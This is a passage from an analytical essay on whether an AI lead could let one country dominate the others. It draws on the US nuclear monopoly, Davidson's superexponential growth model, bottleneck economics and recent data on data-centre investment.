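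The American nuclear monopoly is a test of whether being the only country with a seemingly decisive weapon is enough to dominate others. For four years, no other country could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

The atomic bomb contributed to Japan's surrender in 1945. Afterwards, it let the United States bring most of its soldiers home and still offer Western Europe some protection from the much larger Soviet army. It may have discouraged a Soviet attack, although nobody knows whether Stalin would otherwise have ordered one.

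The American nuclear monopoly didn't make the Soviet Union obey. Moscow refused international control of atomic energy and tightened its hold on Eastern Europe. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but it supplied West Berlin by flying in food and coal.

One reason was that the United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, none of them assembled. In May 1949, a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon concluded that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40% but wouldn't by itself force a surrender. Soviet troops could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.

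American leaders also had political reasons for restraint. According to Winter-Levy, they didn't think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they didn't want another war or the blame for starting one. A future government with a superintelligence might be less restrained, especially if it thought it could win without killing many people. Pimpale argues that very accurate, low-yield nuclear weapons could cut the death toll of a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands.

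The American nuclear monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had passed on details of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists copied it closely. They could eventually have built one without help, so the spying mainly saved them time. In September 1949, the CIA still estimated that the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953. A country that leads in AI could also overestimate how long its lead will last, planning for several years when it has only months.

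An AI monopoly might be worth more than the atomic monopoly was if AI could quickly produce usable weapons. The United States needed years to build enough bombs to threaten the whole Soviet Union, whereas the owner of a superintelligence could run many copies of it at once. But a president who tried to use a lead in AI to control China would be taking a much greater risk than the one Harry Truman declined to take, because China now has hundreds of nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union of 1948 couldn't destroy a single American city.

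## Whether economic growth could leave one country dominant

A country might become dominant without disarming anyone if its economy grew much larger than all the others combined. Tom Davidson describes this route to a decisive strategic advantage in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI. In his view, the leading country wouldn't have to attack anyone or break international norms. He calls his conclusions tentative, and he leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leading country.

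### Why a lead in output might widen

Modern economies have grown roughly exponentially, by about the same percentage each year. If two economies both grow by 2% a year, and one starts eight times as large as the other, it will still be eight times as large a century later.

Davidson thinks AI that could do both mental and physical work would probably make growth superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself would keep rising. Today a country can use its output to build more machines, but it can't build more workers, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. With AGI and capable robots, it could build workers too. More output would pay for more labour, which would produce more output. Davidson illustrates the result with this formula:

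Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is a country's output at the start, *t* is the time that has passed, and *k* sets the speed. The growth rate at any moment equals *k* times output, so a larger economy always grows faster than a smaller one. Suppose *k* is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1:

| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Leader's output ÷ follower's |
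|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 1.33 | 1.3% | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.67 | 1.7% | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 1.96 | 2% | 51 |

The leader's output becomes infinite in year 50, which is impossible, so a real economy would have to leave this path earlier. The follower is on the same path but 50 years behind, since its output doesn't reach 2, the leader's output in year 0, until year 50. As with AI models, a constant delay produces a growing gap.

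*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) gives a historical reason to take superexponential growth seriously. Growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Davidson's explanation is that more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children, and income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since. AI could restore the loop by producing the ideas that additional people used to produce.

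Davidson concluded that growth above 30% a year by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. By contrast, all the economists in a survey he cites thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100, although the survey hadn't asked them to consider advanced AI.

### Trade, supplies, copying and precedent

The formula assumes that each country grows using only its own output. But countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy. Davidson puts the United States at about 25% of world output, so if it tried to grow alone, the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc would need to start with more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

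He thinks AI could get the United States past that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, since a 25% share can't itself grow eightfold. That ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States a 73% share. The United States and its allies together already have more than half of world output.

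Even a country with half of world output would depend on foreign supplies. The United States couldn't make advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML, and to build its own it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader's share of world output would stay the same, and if its output then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. The leader could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten to end it to get better terms.

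The assumption that every country would suffer equally is doubtful. Suppose the leader produces 60% of world output and loses two-thirds of its production, while the other countries lose only one-third of theirs because they keep the chip factories. The leader's share would fall to about 43%, and the others could then outgrow the leader.

Davidson is least certain about how much copying would help other countries keep up with the leader. A leader has to discover new technologies, while other countries can buy its products, take them apart and learn from them. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt existing technologies, and Chinese AI developers have stayed close to American ones in a similar way.

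AI might spread new technology even faster because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. German workers could use American AI to learn how to build advanced robots with their existing machines. The first robots would be in Germany, where they could build more. If one American company had a monopoly on such AI, it could keep most of the profit, but if several competed, the German manufacturers might.

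To prevent this, Washington would have to stop American companies from making profitable sales abroad, including to friendly democracies. Davidson thinks this would make the whole world poorer, Americans included, and would conflict with many Americans' values. He can more easily imagine the United States and its allies restricting sales to authoritarian countries by extending today's export controls. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also block sales abroad, because it could use obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy.

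Finally, outgrowing the world would set a dangerous precedent. If 100 people had equal shares of world output and 51 of them formed a bloc that outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away.

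He concludes that the country leading in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to block copying. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort.

### Whether a six-month lead could be enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, replied that the leader might not have to do much to prevent copying. People take months to get hold of a new product, work out how it was made and start producing their own version. If the leader were progressing 100 times faster than normal, the product would be obsolete by then. Spying would also become harder once AI was doing the secret research.

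Kokotajlo argued that with a six-month lead in a fast intelligence explosion, China or perhaps even Israel could outgrow everyone else, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it. Davidson answered that other countries would have AI too, and that AI should speed up copying as well as invention. He accepted that AI six months behind the leader's might still be too slow to keep up. But once the intelligence explosion levelled off, the followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's, and they could catch up if building robots and factories took years longer.

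Whether growth could leave one country dominant therefore depends heavily on how quickly an economy can produce physical goods. The table assumes that the leader's whole economy starts doubling at the stated rate, while output everywhere else stays flat for six months.

| Time for the leader's output to double | Growth in six months | Leader's final share if it starts with 25% | Leader's final share if it starts with 5% |
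|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 32% | 7% |
| 3 months | 4 times | 57% | 17% |
| 1 month | 64 times | 96% | 77% |

With a six-month lead, the United States would pass half of world output only if its economy doubled about every three months. A small country would have to grow much faster. In his essay, Davidson estimated that robots, factories and other physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. He later added that faster doubling seemed more plausible if an intelligence explosion came first. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence to find much quicker ways of building things, and sees more than a 5% chance of something as extreme as tiny self-replicating machines within three months.

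If AI made economic growth fast enough, a company might become dominant rather than a country. Davidson imagines an AI company that has $1 trillion of physical capital and doubles it every month. After nine months it would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion the rest of the world has now. He considers this unlikely, because the company would need a monopoly on the best AI and a government willing to let it become so powerful.

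### Claiming resources in space

A country could also increase its output by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that collected most of the rest could have far more energy than all the others combined.

Davidson doesn't know whether a contest for the solar system's energy would be winner-take-all. If countries claimed resources in proportion to their output, a country with 60% of world output would get 60% of that energy, and its relative position wouldn't change. To get more than 90%, it would need a large advantage from moving first. In Tullock's formula, that corresponds to an exponent *r* of about 5.4, compared with 1 for proportional shares.

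Space could make a temporary lead permanent, even if countries divided it in proportion to their economic output. Suppose fast growth gave one country 90% of world output before technology reached its limits. Other countries would eventually learn the same technologies and catch up on Earth. But if the leader had already claimed 90% of the solar system, they would still have far fewer resources. The leader would have to defend its claims, so this is partly a military question.

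### The first Great Divergence and a possible second

Historians use the term "Great Divergence" for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the White House's Council of Economic Advisers considers whether AI could cause a second one. The council observes that many poorer countries have been catching up with rich ones over the past 25 years, and suggests that AI could reverse this.

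The paper's evidence that the United States is ahead is mostly about inputs, such as computing power and investment. The United States had about 74% of the world's AI compute in May 2025, and companies there received $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, while those in China received $9 billion. But the council estimates that China's public spending on AI was $56 billion in 2025, so private investment alone exaggerates the gap. The paper also promotes the administration's policies, which it reviews at the end.

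The council lists estimates of the total increase in output from AI over about a decade. Daron Acemoglu expects 0.9–1.6% in the United States, Goldman Sachs expects 7% worldwide, and the highest estimate, from a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, is 20–45% for the United States. If the United States gained 45% and no other country gained anything, its share of world output would rise from 25% to only about 33%.

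A much larger divergence would require AI that could do every human task. The council cites the economist Robin Hanson, whose model implies growth of 45% a year in that case. If one country grew that fast for ten years while the rest of the world did not grow at all, its share would rise from 25% to 93%. But the council mostly leaves AGI out of its analysis, so it says little about the scenario in which one country could become dominant.

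The first Great Divergence is also a poor precedent for one country dominating all others. Britain industrialised first, and it banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843. Other countries copied its factories anyway, and the United States overtook it later in the century. The lasting gap was between a group of industrial countries and the rest. According to the economics blog ChatGDP, Britain's income per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today.

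### Catching up after AGI

ChatGDP's author, who makes grants to help poorer countries grow, expects something similar after AGI. The blog's model starts from the share of tasks that machines do, *f*. With *K* for machines and *L* for workers,

output = (K / f)^f × (L / (1 − f))^(1 − f)

A country can build more machines much more easily than it can add workers, so growth speeds up as machines take over more tasks. Doubling the number of machines raises output by 32% if *f* is 0.4 and by 87% if *f* is 0.9.

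The model assumes that poorer countries automate the same way as the leading ones, but some years later. Wages are one reason for the delay. A robot that costs $50,000 a year to run would save money if it replaced a worker who costs $65,000 in Seattle, but not one who costs $2,000 in Lilongwe, Malawi. Poorer countries also face higher interest rates, and many have less reliable electricity and fewer factories where robots would be useful.

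In the main scenario, full automation takes 15 years in the leading economies and starts ten years later in the developing world, and a fully automated economy grows by 18% a year. After 25 years, average income in the developing world is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. A delay matters more when growth is fast because growth compounds. A country ten years behind the leader is 18% poorer if all countries grow by 2% a year, and 81% poorer if they grow by 18%.

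The same arithmetic makes a wide gap between the United States and China look less likely. ChatGDP counts China among the leading economies because it is already automating its factories quickly. If China started eight months later than the United States and both then grew by 18% a year, China's economy would be only about 10% smaller than if they had started together. A delay that short would leave China far behind only if growth were much faster or China remained unable to use the technology.

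Even the ten-year delay for poorer countries may be an underestimate, because some of them may never automate as fully as the leaders. ChatGDP also mentions the opposite possibility, that AI could supply expertise a country lacks, such as chemical engineering for a factory in Nigeria. The author thinks this would help but wouldn't overcome high machine costs and low wages.

### Why bottlenecks could slow growth

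All these forecasts of fast growth depend on AI and robots being able to do nearly everything. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones argues that growth won't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of "weak links", the tasks that hold back the rest of a process. His example is the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, even though the rest of the shuttle was far more sophisticated.

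History gives some support to this view. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, repeats his point that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Its owner isn't 100 million times as productive, because the computer speeds up only some of the work. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI that replaced all cognitive labour would raise total output by 19%.

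Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, make the idea more precise. If machines could do some tasks in unlimited quantities and people did the rest,

increase in output = (1 / share of tasks left to people)^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They set it to 0.3. At that value, if machines could do an unlimited amount of 95% of tasks, output would be about 3.6 times as large. After that, output could grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining 5%.

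A one-off gain of that size could still change the balance between countries. If the United States alone made it, its share of world output would rise from 25% to about 55%. But growth would then slow instead of compounding, so other countries would have time to make the same gain and restore the old balance.

Jones and Tonetti also use their model, which is built around bottlenecks, to simulate an economy in which automation gradually spreads to more tasks, including research. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across American business, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% by 2040 despite the bottlenecks, and becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

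Other economists think explosive growth could come sooner. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would "dramatically raise the growth rate" in a wide range of models. In a simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, 2026), fully automating software research and 5% of other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if the remaining tasks are automated fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's results depend on the same condition, but they expect the last tasks to take decades to automate.

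Bottlenecks could also affect who benefits. If AI made expert advice and software almost free, factories, energy and minerals would become relatively more valuable. China might then gain a lot from American advances in AI because it has so many factories and robots. The United States would have to automate both physical and mental work at home to keep most of the benefit.

### What growth data show so far

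AI's largest measured effect on the American economy so far comes from building data centres. The council says AI-related investment raised GDP at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. It thinks this "seemingly" rules out the lowest forecasts of AI's effects. But those forecasts are about what people will produce by using AI, and a data centre adds to investment even if nobody uses it productively.

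Much of the spending also goes abroad. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that data-centre spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, with imported equipment accounting for about one percentage point of this. Using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, he finds that the boom had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

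Furman warns in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model can understate the size of such effects. But official trade figures also suggest that imports offset much of the spending's contribution to GDP growth. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the third quarter, AI-related investment added about as much to GDP growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. The American boom is therefore raising output in the countries that make this equipment, which is consistent with Davidson's point about trade.

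Evidence that AI is making people more productive is weaker. Furman calls the signs "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that AI has had only a small effect on overall productivity so far. It attributes most of the recent rise in American productivity growth to causes that came before generative AI. The analysis dates mostly from June 2026, so it leaves out the latest models.

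A more optimistic view is that the gains from AI come after companies have reorganised and trained their staff. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports one expert's claim that a "harvest phase" of such gains started after productivity growth doubled in 2025. If so, productivity should keep rising as more businesses learn to use AI. One year's increase isn't enough to confirm this, since productivity also varies with the business cycle.

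Spending on data centres may become a much larger part of the economy. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that it will total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of American GDP a year. This would still be domestic investment, with much of the equipment imported, and the figures don't yet show anything like the self-sustaining growth in Davidson's formula. But they don't rule it out, because the formula applies to an economy in which machines can do nearly all the work, which today's machines can't.

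### Falling behind while getting richer

A country can be outgrown and still become richer. In Davidson's example, the follower's output almost doubles in 49 years, while its share of the two countries' combined output falls from 33% to 2%. The European Union has already had a milder version of this experience. By the council's figures, its share of world output fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025, but Europeans became considerably richer over the same period.

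For many purposes, absolute gains matter most. If AI helps researchers cure cancer, a Chinese patient benefits no less because Americans are also cured. Cheap imports can also raise living standards in countries that lag behind, although ChatGDP points out that people still need an income to buy them. Relative output matters more when countries compete for the same thing, such as scarce minerals, political influence or military superiority. If the leader's economy were 51 times as large as the follower's, it could match the follower's entire output by spending 2% of its own.

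A government may have to choose between higher output and a larger share of world output. Suppose the United States starts with an output of 25 and the rest of the world with 75. If they trade freely and everyone grows fivefold, American output reaches 125 and the rest of the world's reaches 375, so the American share stays at 25%. If the US government blocks trade and copying, American output might grow only fourfold, to 100, while the rest of the world's grows to 90. The United States would then have 53% of world output and could outgrow everyone else, but Americans would be a fifth poorer than under free trade and everyone else would be far poorer.

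The rest of the world would have strong reasons to resist such a policy. Even if the United States came to produce 99% of world output, it would still have to overcome China's nuclear deterrent to turn economic dominance into complete domination.
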